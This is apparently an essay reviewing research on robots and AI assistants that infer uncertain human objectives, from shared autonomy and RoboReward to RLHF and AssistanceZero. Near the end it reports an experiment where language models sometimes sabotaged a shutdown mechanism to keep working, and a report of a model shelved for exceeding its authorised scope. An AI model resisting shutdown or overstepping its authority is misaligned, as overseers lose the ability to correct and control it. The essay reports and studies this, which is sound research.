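Most of these projects tested a robot working alongside one person. A larger part of robot learning research has focused on general policies that carry out many tasks from written instructions. These policies improve with practice, which requires a reward. Writing a reward function for every task takes too long, so researchers train one model to watch the robot and score how well it did.

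In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained such a model. Their colleagues included Levine and Chelsea Finn, one of the three researchers Russell had named in 2020. The model takes an instruction and a video of a robot's attempt, and scores the attempt from 1 (no progress) to 5 (success). Most recorded attempts are successes, so the team created examples of failure by cutting some videos off before the task was finished and pairing others with instructions the robot had not followed. The final training set had about 45,000 scored examples.

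On a separate set of 2,831 videos, their two models ranked first and fourth among the 22 they tested, ahead of much larger commercial ones. A real robot learned better when rewarded with scores from the larger of their two models than with scores from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but it learned best with scores from people.

This model takes the instruction as given. Suppose someone says "put the cup on the table" when there are two cups, and the robot picks the one they didn't want. The video matches the instruction, so it should get a 5. The artificial failures train the model to detect mismatches between a video and an instruction, but they can't train it to detect when the instruction leaves unclear what the person wanted.

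*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 114 methods and defined all of them as functions of a task and some evidence about what the robot did. The methods estimate such things as whether the robot finished, how far it got, which of two attempts was better, and how much longer it will need. Any uncertainty they express is about these estimates. A success probability of 0.7, for example, means that the robot may have failed to put the cup on the table, but it doesn't measure whether the person wanted that cup.

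These models often don't even indicate when success is uncertain. Liang and colleagues tested 27 of them on videos from real robots, including some that didn't show the decisive detail, and none flagged the view as insufficient. The survey also cites a study in which reward models gave high scores to unsafe or only superficially correct behaviour that human judges rejected. A robot trained against such a model will learn to produce more of that behaviour.

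Some of these models do learn from human preferences. In one method in the survey, people compare attempts by a criterion they describe in their own words. But the learning happens before the robot is deployed. The finished model gives one score for each instruction and attempt, which averages out any disagreement among the people who trained it, so the robot again has a fixed objective.

The treatment of human interventions has changed in a similar way. When a person pushed Bajcsy's robot arm, the arm changed its objective before the movement was over. In current robot learning, when a person takes over from a failing robot, the intervention usually becomes training data. PreferenceFlow, another method in the survey, treats an intervention as evidence that the person's action was better than the robot's, and uses many such comparisons to train a model that guides the policy. Reward-DAgger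 uses an already trained reward model to detect when the task seems to be going badly, and then asks a person for help, whereas Ren's planner asks when it can't tell which option is right.

A designer could combine the two approaches, because the reward model takes the task as an input and can score a plan under more than one. Suppose a robot gives "fetch the cup" a probability of 0.6 and "fetch the bowl" 0.4. It could score a plan under both instructions and average the results, weighted by probability. A plan that scores 5 for the cup and 1 for the bowl would average 3.4. Asking first could lead to a 5 either way, so it would look better unless the interruption lowered the score by more than 1.6.

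## How widely the field adopted uncertain objectives, and why

A robot would pass all five tests of adoption if it considered several possible instructions and asked which was right when the answer was worth the interruption, but few robots pass all five. The table shows the results for seven systems built between 2012 and 2026.

| Robot | Infers the objective | Keeps a belief | Updates it during the task | Acts on the whole belief | Asks or yields because it is unsure |
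|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy blending (2012) | Yes | Optional | Yes | No | Partly: helps less |
| Hindsight optimization (2015) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: holds back, never asks |
| Questions about driving preferences (2017) | Yes | Yes | No | When choosing questions | Asks |
| Arm that learns from pushes (2017) | Yes | No | Yes | No | No: yields because of its spring |
| Language planner that asks for help (2023) | Yes | Partly: scored options | Yes | No | Asks |
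| Robot cook (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Asks |
| Entropy-based controller (2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yields, never asks |

Only two systems pass every test. The robot cook does so by asking questions, and the entropy-based controller does so by yielding. Most of the evidence for the cook comes from simulated cooking. The arm that learns from pushes fails three of the tests, but its user study found some of the clearest benefits. People put much less effort into correcting it than into correcting a robot that did not learn.

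Russell's claim therefore holds up well if "successful" means that robots help people more when they infer objectives than when they ignore them. There is less evidence that a belief over possible objectives works better than a single best guess, because few experiments varied only this difference. The best evidence comes from Javdani's grasping and feeding studies, in which both robots made the same predictions but only one acted on all of them. That robot was faster, though people in the grasping study did not clearly prefer it.

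The entropy-based controller provides more indirect evidence. Genua and colleagues report that it took 2.6 seconds on average to reach 90 per cent confidence about which item a person wanted, while a whole pick took 4.4 seconds. A robot that waited for that much confidence would have left the person to do more than half of a typical pick alone. But the participants were 22 years old on average, picked items in an order the researchers had set, and had already practised the task.

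Some robots get information from people without asking a question. *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (2020) describes a robot arm that chooses the control mode in which the person's next input will reveal most about their goal. Suppose a cup and a bowl stand at the same height, one on the left and one on the right. In the mode that moves the robot's hand up and down, the person would give the same input for either object. If the robot switches to the mode that moves the hand sideways, the person's first input shows which object they want.

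The robot in *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) moves in a way that shows its estimate of the person's goal. This should let the person correct a wrong estimate sooner.

### When learning a user's preferences pays off

In the study of physical corrections, the robot began with a wrong objective, so learning was almost certain to help. A group at the University of Michigan, working with the US Air Force Research Laboratory, also tried the comparison with a robot whose fixed objective was already good (Bhat and Shi, 2023, *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*).

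Participants played a soldier in a computer game, searching 40 sites for gunmen. At each site, a drone reported the probability of a threat, and a software agent recommended either going straight in or sending an armoured robot first, but the player made the final choice. Sending the robot took about 15 seconds. A player who met a gunman without it lost 5 points of health.

The agent modelled the player's objective as

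reward = −w × (health lost) − (1 − w) × (time lost),

where w, between 0 and 1, is how much the player cares about health. It kept a belief over w and updated it after every choice. Its model of people adds trust to the noisily rational person. With probability t, the player simply follows the recommendation. Otherwise the player makes a noisily rational choice, which agrees with the recommendation with probability q. The chance of following it is therefore

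t + (1 − t)q.

Suppose t is 0.5 and the agent recommends going straight in. Without the recommendation, a player who cares mostly about health would go straight in with probability 0.1, and one who cares mostly about time would do so with probability 0.8. The agent initially considers the two types equally likely. If the player refuses, the probability that they care mostly about health rises to 0.82. If the player goes in, it falls only to 0.38. Agreement is weaker evidence than refusal because the player may have been following the advice out of trust.

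Bhat and Shi compared three versions of the agent. The first kept a fixed weight and assumed the player shared it. The second learned the player's weight but used it only to predict the player's trust and behaviour, and based its recommendations on its own weight. The third learned the player's weight and adopted it as its own. Each participant played one mission with each version.

In the first experiment, with 30 students, the agents started with a good estimate of what players wanted, taken from earlier players at the same university. In the second, with 24 students, the agents started with every weight equally likely.

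| | Fixed weight | Learns, keeps its own weight | Learns and adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good starting estimate** | | | |
| Average trust, from 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| **No starting estimate** | | | |
| Average trust, from 0 to 1 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
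| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

When there was no good starting estimate, players trusted the adaptive agent more than either of the others (p < 0.001 and p = 0.003). They also found it less frustrating and thought they had performed better with it. Their actual performance, which combined remaining health and time according to each player's stated preferences, did not differ significantly between agents.

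Learning the player's preferences increased trust only when the agent also adopted them. The agent that learned them without adopting them earned about as little trust as the one that learned nothing.

With a good starting estimate, learning brought no measurable benefit. Players were less willing to rely on the adaptive agent than on the fixed one (p = 0.012), perhaps because its changes made it less predictable, as Bhat and Shi suggest. The standard model's fixed objective may therefore do just as well if a designer can find out in advance what users want and the users are alike.

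The same group's book chapter, *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* by Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), suggests why trust rose while performance did not. Players usually had enough information to decide for themselves, and they made similar choices with all three agents. The adaptive agent's recommendations matched those choices more often, so people may have trusted it partly because it recommended what they were going to do anyway.

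The chapter's user study is the second experiment again, so it adds no independent evidence. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* by Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), an earlier study of 12 engineering students, also found that participants trusted the adaptive agent most. The researchers were still collecting data at the time, so the later sample may include the same students.

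The chapter also includes a simulation that varied how many sites contained a threat. When 30 per cent did, simulated people trusted an agent with different priorities almost as much as one that shared theirs. At 70 per cent, different priorities reduced trust much more. Trust was also generally low when the person and the agent were both extremely cautious, even though they shared an objective, because the simulated person judged each recommendation by its outcome. Sending the armoured robot into an empty building looked like a waste of time, even if it had been the sensible choice beforehand.

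### How common beliefs are in research

*Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration*, by Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis (2024), is the closest thing to a survey of current practice. It covers mainly the three years before it appeared and favours work on physical robots. Hoffman and colleagues found that researchers often infer intentions with Bayes' rule, or with Markov decision processes in which the person's state of mind is hidden. Modelling uncertainty about people's goals is therefore normal in this part of the field. Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis had both worked on shared autonomy, so they knew the research well but were not independent judges of it.

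Robots that keep a probability distribution over a person's goals do not always use the whole distribution when they act. In two of the assistive systems in the review, by Jain and Argall and by Iregui and colleagues, the robot calculates a probability for each goal and then picks the most likely one. Choi and colleagues trained a neural network to map where a person is likely to put down an object. This is again a predict-then-act system, in which the robot waits until its uncertainty falls below a threshold and then commits to one place.

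*Legible Shared Autonomy* describes the same habit as standard practice in 2026, with robots using a belief about the goal to "silently assist toward the most likely goal". A 2025 review, *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, is more favourable, saying that designers use POMDPs or Bayesian inference to plan when the goal is uncertain. Both accounts can be right, since the review covers the available methods, while *Legible Shared Autonomy* describes a typical robot.

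Researchers also disagree about how a robot should act when it is uncertain about a person's goal. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) offers a proof that a robot should help less the more uncertain it is about the goal. That makes sense when helping with one goal hinders another, but it cannot be a rule for every task. The robot in Javdani's feeding study could usefully turn the fork before it had any evidence of which bite the person wanted.

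Nobody appears to have published a count of how many robots keep a belief about a person's objective, or how many act on that belief or ask questions because of it. Hoffman and colleagues give no such figure, and they leave out preference learning, learning from demonstration and self-driving cars, which excludes much of the work by the researchers Russell named. *Human-robot collaboration and machine learning* (2021) analysed 45 papers but grouped them by features such as task type and measures of success. *Physically assistive robots* (Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak, 2024) is organised around interfaces, levels of autonomy and adaptation.

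Anyone counting how often the field adopted uncertain objectives would have to separate uncertainty about what the person wants from uncertainty about what the robot can do. Du and colleagues describe ThriftyDAgger, which asks for human help when a situation is unfamiliar or failure seems likely. It could be mistaken for an example of uncertain objectives because it asks when unsure, but it may not involve any uncertainty about what the person wants.

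Social navigation, in which robots move around people, is another partial exception. Hoffman and colleagues found that these robots usually predict where someone will walk in the next few moments and rarely infer why. A robot crossing a hospital corridor may be able to avoid a nurse without knowing whether she is going to a patient or to lunch.

### What assistive products run

Uncertain objectives seem to have had much less effect on the devices people can buy. According to *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users*, users control current wheelchair-mounted arms through the wheelchair's input, such as its joystick. One expert user of a Kinova arm told researchers that picking up a piece of fruit and bringing it to the mouth could take up to 45 minutes.

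*Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users* notes that robotic arms for wheelchair users have traditionally required the mode switching that shared autonomy was meant to reduce. The arm continually receives evidence about what its user wants, but ordinary control software doesn't use it.

Obi, a commercial feeding robot, lets the user specify the objective directly, so the software doesn't need to infer it. The diner uses one switch to choose a compartment of the plate and another to call for the food. This may well be the better design for someone who can reliably press a switch.

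Driver assistance for powered wheelchairs has reached the market mainly as collision avoidance. LUCI, an add-on for these chairs, slows or stops them near obstacles and drops, which it can do without estimating where the driver is going. Research on controlling devices with brain signals has a similar emphasis. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* found that 18 of the papers it covered (27 per cent) explicitly discussed shared control, and that designers had used it mainly for emergency stops, obstacle avoidance and partly automatic navigation.

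Manufacturers seldom publish their control software, so a product could assign probabilities to its user's possible goals without outsiders knowing. Still, one plausible cause of the gap between research and products is that in most experiments the robot is told in advance which few objects are on the table, while a product has to recognise whatever is in its owner's kitchen. Another is that users may be reluctant to share control. *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* (2020) suggests this is partly because they don't understand what the robot is trying to do, and tests augmented-reality displays that show them the robot's goal and strategy.

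### Why researchers adopted inference

The constant evidence people supply does not by itself explain why some robots infer human objectives, because other robots receive similar evidence and don't use it this way. Someone steering an arm sends it new input many times a second, so an arm that infers the person's goal can soon improve a poor first guess. The Kinova arm receives the same kind of signal but infers nothing from it. People may also work near factory robots all day, yet those robots usually follow fixed programs. Zhang and Doyle's *Integrating intention-based systems in human-robot interaction* (2023) observes that many robots use sensors to avoid harming people but cannot interpret what those people are doing or intend to do, which makes them "passive reactors".

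A factory robot often has little reason to infer its objective, because the employer has already decided which seam it should weld and nothing the nearest worker does will change that. It has more reason to do so when its objective depends on the choices of the worker beside it. Hoffman and colleagues describe an assembly robot, built by Cramer and colleagues, that treats the worker's preferred order of assembly as the hidden part of a POMDP and updates its belief about that order as the worker picks up parts.

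Another explanation is that the robots choose among only a few goals, which keeps the calculations manageable. The arm that learns from pushes doesn't fit this explanation, because its objective could take infinitely many values. Researchers may also have kept the lists of goals short because their methods require it. Hoffman and colleagues point out that most research reduces intentions to a choice among a few goals, positions or strategies, whereas people have conditional plans and weak preferences. And if there are only six items to choose from, a person who can easily press buttons could select one directly, so the robot wouldn't need to infer the choice.

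Short tasks also make it easier to treat objectives as uncertain. A person's goal seldom changes during a four-second reach, and the robot doesn't have to predict far ahead. Most of the work that Hoffman and colleagues reviewed looks only at the person's immediate next action or activity. But task length better explains which kind of uncertainty roboticists adopted than why they adopted it, since a welding robot's task is just as short and its objective is fixed. In the 1990s, researchers built "belief-desire-intention" models meant to represent lasting intentions, false beliefs and plans that depend on later events. Roboticists have mostly replaced these with probabilistic models that are easier to compute but represent much less of what people intend.

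Robots can more easily act on an uncertain guess when their mistakes are visible and reversible. If the hand moves towards the wrong cup, the person notices and pulls it back. When mistakes are hard to undo, designers have a reason to keep track of unlikely possibilities. Bandyopadhyay's robot kept a belief about where pedestrians were going because hitting one would be hard to undo.

Differences between users explain more of the adoption. In the Michigan study, learning a player's preferences helped when the agents lacked a good estimate of them, but not when earlier players had already supplied one. Inference can also be useful when users are alike, because the same person may want the cup now and the bowl a minute later, and the robot can't work out which from any amount of data about the average user.

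The field's expectations about evidence may also matter. Papers on assistive robots usually include a user study, and a robot that ignores what participants want will generally do badly in one. This gives designers a reason to infer objectives but not to track uncertainty about them, since the arm with a point estimate did well with its participants. The first papers on assistance games gave uncertainty a larger role than most robotics papers did, and their experiments used simulated people.

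These cases suggest that inference is worthwhile when a designer can't predict the objective, when showing it is easier than stating it, and when the person's behaviour reveals it early enough for the robot to help. The welding robot doesn't meet the first condition, and Obi doesn't need to meet the second. A joystick-controlled arm on a wheelchair meets all three, which is probably why so much of the research has concerned such arms. Commercial versions still don't infer goals, which suggests that usefulness in the laboratory was not enough for commercial adoption.

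### The people who connected robotics and alignment

Anca Dragan developed policy blending with Siddhartha Srinivasa during her doctoral work at Carnegie Mellon. She joined Berkeley in 2015 and set up the InterACT Lab, which studies how robots can work with and around people. In 2016 Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, with Dragan as one of its principal investigators. Dragan and Russell published the assistance-game paper that year. Its first author, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, was a doctoral student they supervised with the roboticist Pieter Abbeel. Hadfield-Menell later joined the MIT faculty.

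Dorsa Sadigh and Chelsea Finn, the other two researchers whom Russell named in 2020, also had ties to Berkeley, where both earned their doctorates before moving to Stanford. This further weakens his description of the work as an independent thread, at least for the people he had in mind, though that description still fits the earlier groups in Leuven and Oregon. The Berkeley connections help explain how the idea passed between robotics and alignment, but roboticists had adopted it before they existed.

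By 2024, human-robot interaction researchers had come to commonly cite alignment papers. Bhat and Shi discuss work on assistance games, pragmatic robots and obedience as prior research on their own problem. Hoffman and colleagues present cooperative inverse reinforcement learning alongside cross-training, in which a person and a robot swap roles to learn a shared task.

Some of the same researchers have since joined or founded AI companies. In 2024 Dragan became head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, and Finn and Sergey Levine co-founded Physical Intelligence to build general-purpose models for controlling robots. Their later work does not necessarily use the earlier methods. RoboReward, which Finn and Levine co-wrote in 2026, does not maintain a probability distribution over what the person wanted.

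## Uncertain objectives in general AI assistants, 2017 to 2026

AI companies train chatbots using reward models much like those that Finn, Levine and their colleagues trained for robots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), AI companies ask people to compare pairs of answers, fit a reward model to their choices, and train the chatbot to give answers that score highly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used an influential early version of this method to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017).

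### Learning a reward from comparisons

A person watches two clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network predicts a reward for each moment of a clip. Its training assumes that the person is noisily rational, so that

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)],

where R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. If R₁ is 3 and R₂ is 2, the person should pick clip 1 with probability 0.73. If they pick clip 2, training narrows the gap.

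Raters sometimes get easy comparisons wrong, which this formula predicts will almost never happen, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random. The predicted probability that the person picks the better clip then never exceeds 0.95, however far apart the clips are, which limits how much one careless answer can distort the rewards.

The robot practises while people compare clips of what it does and the network adjusts to their answers. Contractors typically took three to five seconds per comparison. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to demonstrate and hard to describe in a reward function.

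In the same year, Sadigh's group had people compare clips of simulated driving. Their method infers rewards in much the same way as Christiano and colleagues' but represents uncertainty differently. Sadigh's method kept a probability distribution over a few weights, one for each feature of the driving. A neural network has far too many weights for that, so Christiano and colleagues trained several networks on different random samples of the answers and used their disagreement to measure uncertainty. If three networks give clip 1 a 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 chance of being preferred, the comparison is worth showing to someone. If all three give 0.5, they predict that the person would be guessing, so another pair will probably be more useful.

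Christiano and colleagues used the networks' disagreement to choose which clips people compared. They called this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it made the results worse. They trained the robot on the average of the networks' predictions, so the disagreement did not affect how the robot moved. They described the method as an instance of the assistance game in which the person can only state preferences.

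In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan later used one formula for comparisons, demonstrations, pushes and switching a robot off. They treat each as a noisily rational choice from a set of options, even when nobody lists the options. Someone comparing two clips chooses between two options, while someone pushing a robot arm chooses that push over every other push and over leaving the arm alone. In this sense, a chatbot's raters and Bajcsy's participants supplied the same kind of evidence.

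### What a frozen reward model leaves out

Chatbot developers usually train a reward model, freeze it, and optimise the chatbot against it until the next round of training, as *The Specification Trap* describes. A single frozen network gives a definite score to every answer, even those unlike any that people have compared, and optimisation tends to find the answers it overrates. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training prevented this, because people could mark down each overrated behaviour as it appeared.

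*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) found that a learned reward can work for the agent that trained alongside it but fail to train a new agent from scratch. One likely reason is that people compared only clips the first agent produced.

Ambiguous requests cause a different problem. Suppose many users ask a chatbot to shorten a report. Sixty per cent want a single page and 40 per cent want a light trim, and the right version is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. The single page scores 6 on average and the light trim 4. Asking users which they want subtracts 1 but leads to the right version, so it scores 9. However, a rater who judges only the next message sees a question and no report, and may score it below either version. If so, a chatbot trained on such ratings will send everyone a single page.

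*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) argues that RLHF discourages a chatbot from asking clarifying questions or hedging because it rewards single replies. The problem comes from scoring each reply separately, not from freezing the reward model. A frozen model could score whole conversations, and a chatbot trained on those scores could learn that asking a good question early leads to a better result. It would then use what each user told it, which would satisfy Russell's run-time condition even though its network doesn't change after release.

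### Learning and acting together

Rohin Shah and colleagues, including Dragan and Russell, argued in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) that a machine should not have to finish learning the reward before it acts. In their example, a robot must bake a pie for someone who is busy elsewhere. It doesn't know which fruit she wants, but every pie needs dough. If the robot plans its learning and its actions together, it can make the dough now and ask about the fruit when she returns, whereas a robot that plans them separately has to wait for her or guess.

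Javdani's feeding robot did something similar when it turned the fork before it had any evidence of which bite the person wanted. Planning both together also shows when an answer would not change what the robot does. If the kitchen has only apples, the robot has no reason to ask about cherries.

Christiano's simulated robots learned and acted in the same period, but they chose each action as if the current reward estimate were correct. Such a robot might make the dough first by chance, but never to leave time for a question.

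The drawback, as with Javdani's arm, is that a POMDP takes a lot of computation to solve. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

### A building assistant with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

Laidlaw and colleagues, again including Dragan and Russell, built an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in a version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. A person sees a transparent blueprint of a house and builds it in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 spaces. Each space holds one of ten block types, including air. An assistant in the same grid can also place and break blocks, but it can't see the blueprint.

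A correct action earns the pair 1 point and an incorrect one loses them 1. If the assistant estimates that a block has probability p of being right, placing it should therefore score p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average. Suppose a space has a 0.4 chance of being wood, a 0.4 chance of being stone and a 0.2 chance of being empty. A block probably belongs there, but placing either kind would score −0.2 on average, so the assistant should wait. If the person then lays stone next to the space and the probability of stone rises to 0.8, placing stone would score 0.6 on average.

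Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns by trial and error without planning ahead. Most of the assistant's early block placements were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. The shared reward added to the problem because it also depended on the other player's moves, which made it hard to tell which of the assistant's actions had helped. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks worked slightly better, but the researchers warned that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the person from placing blocks that it could place itself.

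AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, which learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's search requires the rules and the score, but in the building game the score depends on a blueprint the assistant can't see, and the next state depends on what the person does.

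The network therefore reads the history of the game so far and produces four outputs:

- how promising each of the assistant's actions is
- how much reward is likely to follow from here
- the probability of each block type in each space of the finished house
- the probability of each action the person might take next

The search tries out sequences of moves in simulation. At each step it picks a promising action for the assistant, samples an action for the person from the network's predictions, and works out the new state of the grid. It then estimates the reward by averaging over possible houses,

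R̂ = Σ p(θ | history) R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), summed over all θ.

The score is a sum over single blocks, so the assistant can use the probabilities for each space instead of adding up 10⁴⁰⁰ terms, which would be impossible. After many simulations, it favours the actions that the search visited most.

This search makes separate predictions for each simulated future, based on what the person did in that future, so it can account for how much the assistant would learn by waiting. Hindsight optimization instead assumes that the assistant is about to learn the goal.

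A version of the assistant without memory contributed nothing to the house, probably because the evidence about the blueprint is spread over many moves. Removing the search from the finished assistant, however, made no difference. The network had learned to choose good actions directly, much as Reddy's flying assistant did, and no longer needed to average over goals at every step.

### How well the building assistant did

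Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants modelled on current products. The first, which resembled a code-completion tool, learned from 10,000 simulated building sessions to predict the builder's next action without seeing the blueprint, and acted when it was confident. The second started from the first one's network and then learned to imitate an expert human assistant, as chatbots learn to imitate written examples before RLHF. The table gives average results with a simulated builder.

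| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder's next action | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built a house five times each. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human, in varying orders. They placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person broke a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra layer.

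This is the best evidence so far that an assistance game can work with a very large number of goals. It is weaker evidence that assistance games are better than RLHF, because Laidlaw and colleagues did not test an assistant trained with full RLHF. They thought raters would struggle to judge single actions, most of which are just steps left or right. The imitating assistant also learned from only nine recorded sessions of human help, while AssistanceZero could practise with a simulated builder for as long as necessary. As in the studies of physical corrections, the researchers gave participants the objective, so nobody changed their mind about what kind of house they wanted.

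### Chatbots that ask

Laidlaw and colleagues also sketched how to turn a conversation into an assistance game. The messages are the actions, and the hidden objective is a written description of a task. One language model plays a user who has that task in mind, and another judges at the end whether the chatbot completed it. Since the chatbot never sees the description, it should learn to ask about whatever the user's first message leaves out.

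Other researchers were already training chatbots to account for how a reply affects the rest of the conversation. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2025), Zhang, Knox and Choi had replies rated by the answer the user would eventually get, so a good clarifying question could score higher than a quick guess. In *CollabLLM* (2025), Shirley Wu and colleagues simulated how a conversation might continue after each reply and rewarded the reply for its long-term effect. In their study with 201 people, satisfaction rose by 17.6 per cent and the time people spent fell by 10.4 per cent.

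Developers also write rules about ambiguous requests. OpenAI tells its models in the Model Spec to weigh the harm a mistake could do against the burden of asking a question, and to ask more before large or expensive tasks. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to look for the most plausible reading of a request and to seek clarification when the request is genuinely ambiguous.

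A chatbot can follow such rules without keeping a belief about what the user wants. It may ask a question out of habit, because questions scored well after similar messages in training. To ask because of a belief, a system must assign meaningful probability to several objectives and calculate that the answer could change what it does. Ren's robot planner comes closer to this, since it scores the possible actions and asks when more than one passes a threshold.

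Varying the stakes is one way to tell whether an assistant weighs outcomes or asks out of a habit triggered by ambiguous wording. Suppose a user has two folders of old drafts and writes "open the old drafts" or "delete the old drafts". The requests are equally ambiguous, but opening the wrong folder wastes a few seconds, while deleting it may destroy months of work. An assistant that weighs outcomes will ask before deleting and probably not before opening, whereas one acting out of habit will ask in both cases or neither.

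With good training, an assistant that acts from habit could pass this test too, just as AssistanceZero's network learned to act well without its search. In familiar situations, the user may never notice whether the assistant is calculating or following a habit. The difference matters more in situations the training did not cover, because an assistant that relies on habit does not calculate what to do.

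Evidence on whether current models accept human control is less encouraging. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, learned that they would be shut down before finishing their tasks. Some models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and kept working. Most resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, even though these normally take priority over the user's. In September 2026 Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The report does not show that uncertainty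 about the model's objective would have helped.

### The argument for transfer

The case for applying the robotics results to general assistants starts with the mathematics. Robots and assistants both serve someone whose objective they can't observe, get evidence from that person's behaviour, and have to act before the evidence is complete. Bayes' rule applies whether that evidence is a joystick input or a sentence. Chat users also send corrections and follow-up requests, so new evidence arrives during use. AssistanceZero showed that learned predictions can replace the short lists of goals that kept the problem manageable for early robots.

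Designers of general assistants also can't predict what a user will want, which is the condition that most clearly favoured inference in robotics. The other conditions that favoured it don't always hold. Users can often state an objective in words more easily than they can show it, and an agent that works alone for hours after one instruction gets far less evidence than a robot arm that someone is steering with a joystick.

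The argument is sound, but it shows only that the same kind of calculation applies to general assistants as to robots. Good results also depend on the calculation's inputs, which differ between the two in several ways.

### Objectives without a list

The hidden objectives in early assistance games were simple, partly because the available solvers could handle little else. In the LessWrong essay *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a researcher recalls that these objectives were generally low-dimensional, so a few numbers could describe each one.

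AssistanceZero's 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses don't fully answer this, because the number overstates how hard it is to identify the right one. If every house were equally likely, identifying one would take about 1,329 perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions. But real houses are much more predictable. Walls continue, roofs are usually symmetrical, and one corrected block can show what a whole row should be. The test houses also came from the same collection as the training houses.

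Nobody has a comparable collection of everything a person might want from a general assistant, or a scoring rule that divides those wants into separate blocks. Russell points out that people pursue goals at many levels at once. Someone writing an essay is also writing its introduction, choosing a word and pressing a key. An assistant that watches them delete a paragraph has to work out which of those goals has changed.

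Language models help here because they can propose goals that no designer listed, as they did for the tabletop robots in Fu's study. Russell also cites theoretical results for machines that know very little. Such a machine should avoid changing things if it doesn't know their value to people, and it can take actions that leave the person with more options. This is sensible advice for a robot in someone's kitchen, but it gives less guidance to an assistant reorganising a company's files, because the user has asked for large changes.

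### Wrong models of people

Every model that an assistant uses to interpret people is partly wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan proved that a small error in such a model can, in the worst case, produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward.

The noisily rational model shows how this can happen. With β = 1 and two options, the difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds of choosing the better option. If someone picks that option 99 per cent of the time, the inferred difference is ln 99, or about 4.6; at 99.9 per cent, it is ln 999, or about 6.9. This change of less than one percentage point raises the estimate by half, whereas the same change near 50 per cent would move it by only about 0.04. Mistakes about very rare behaviour are therefore the most damaging, and also the hardest to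 detect, because there is so little data on that behaviour.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan also proved that, under assumptions they considered reasonable, the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. Better models of people would then reliably give better inferences, and the worst cases would need an unlucky combination of errors.

In AssistanceZero, Laidlaw and colleagues tested eight models of human builders, including one close to the noisily rational model. That model predicted people's actions poorly and built far too fast, finishing 79 per cent of a house in three minutes when real people finished 25 per cent. Models that imitated recorded players predicted their actions well but built too slowly. Combining imitation with planning gave roughly the right speed, at 26 per cent in three minutes, and produced the best assistants. The reward-based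 models, including the nearly noisily rational one, produced the worst.

So the model behind most of the robotics work did badly in a task only moderately more complicated than reaching for a cup. But 18 recorded sessions with five people were enough to build a better one. Chatbot developers have records of enormous numbers of conversations, so general assistants may have an advantage over robots on this point.

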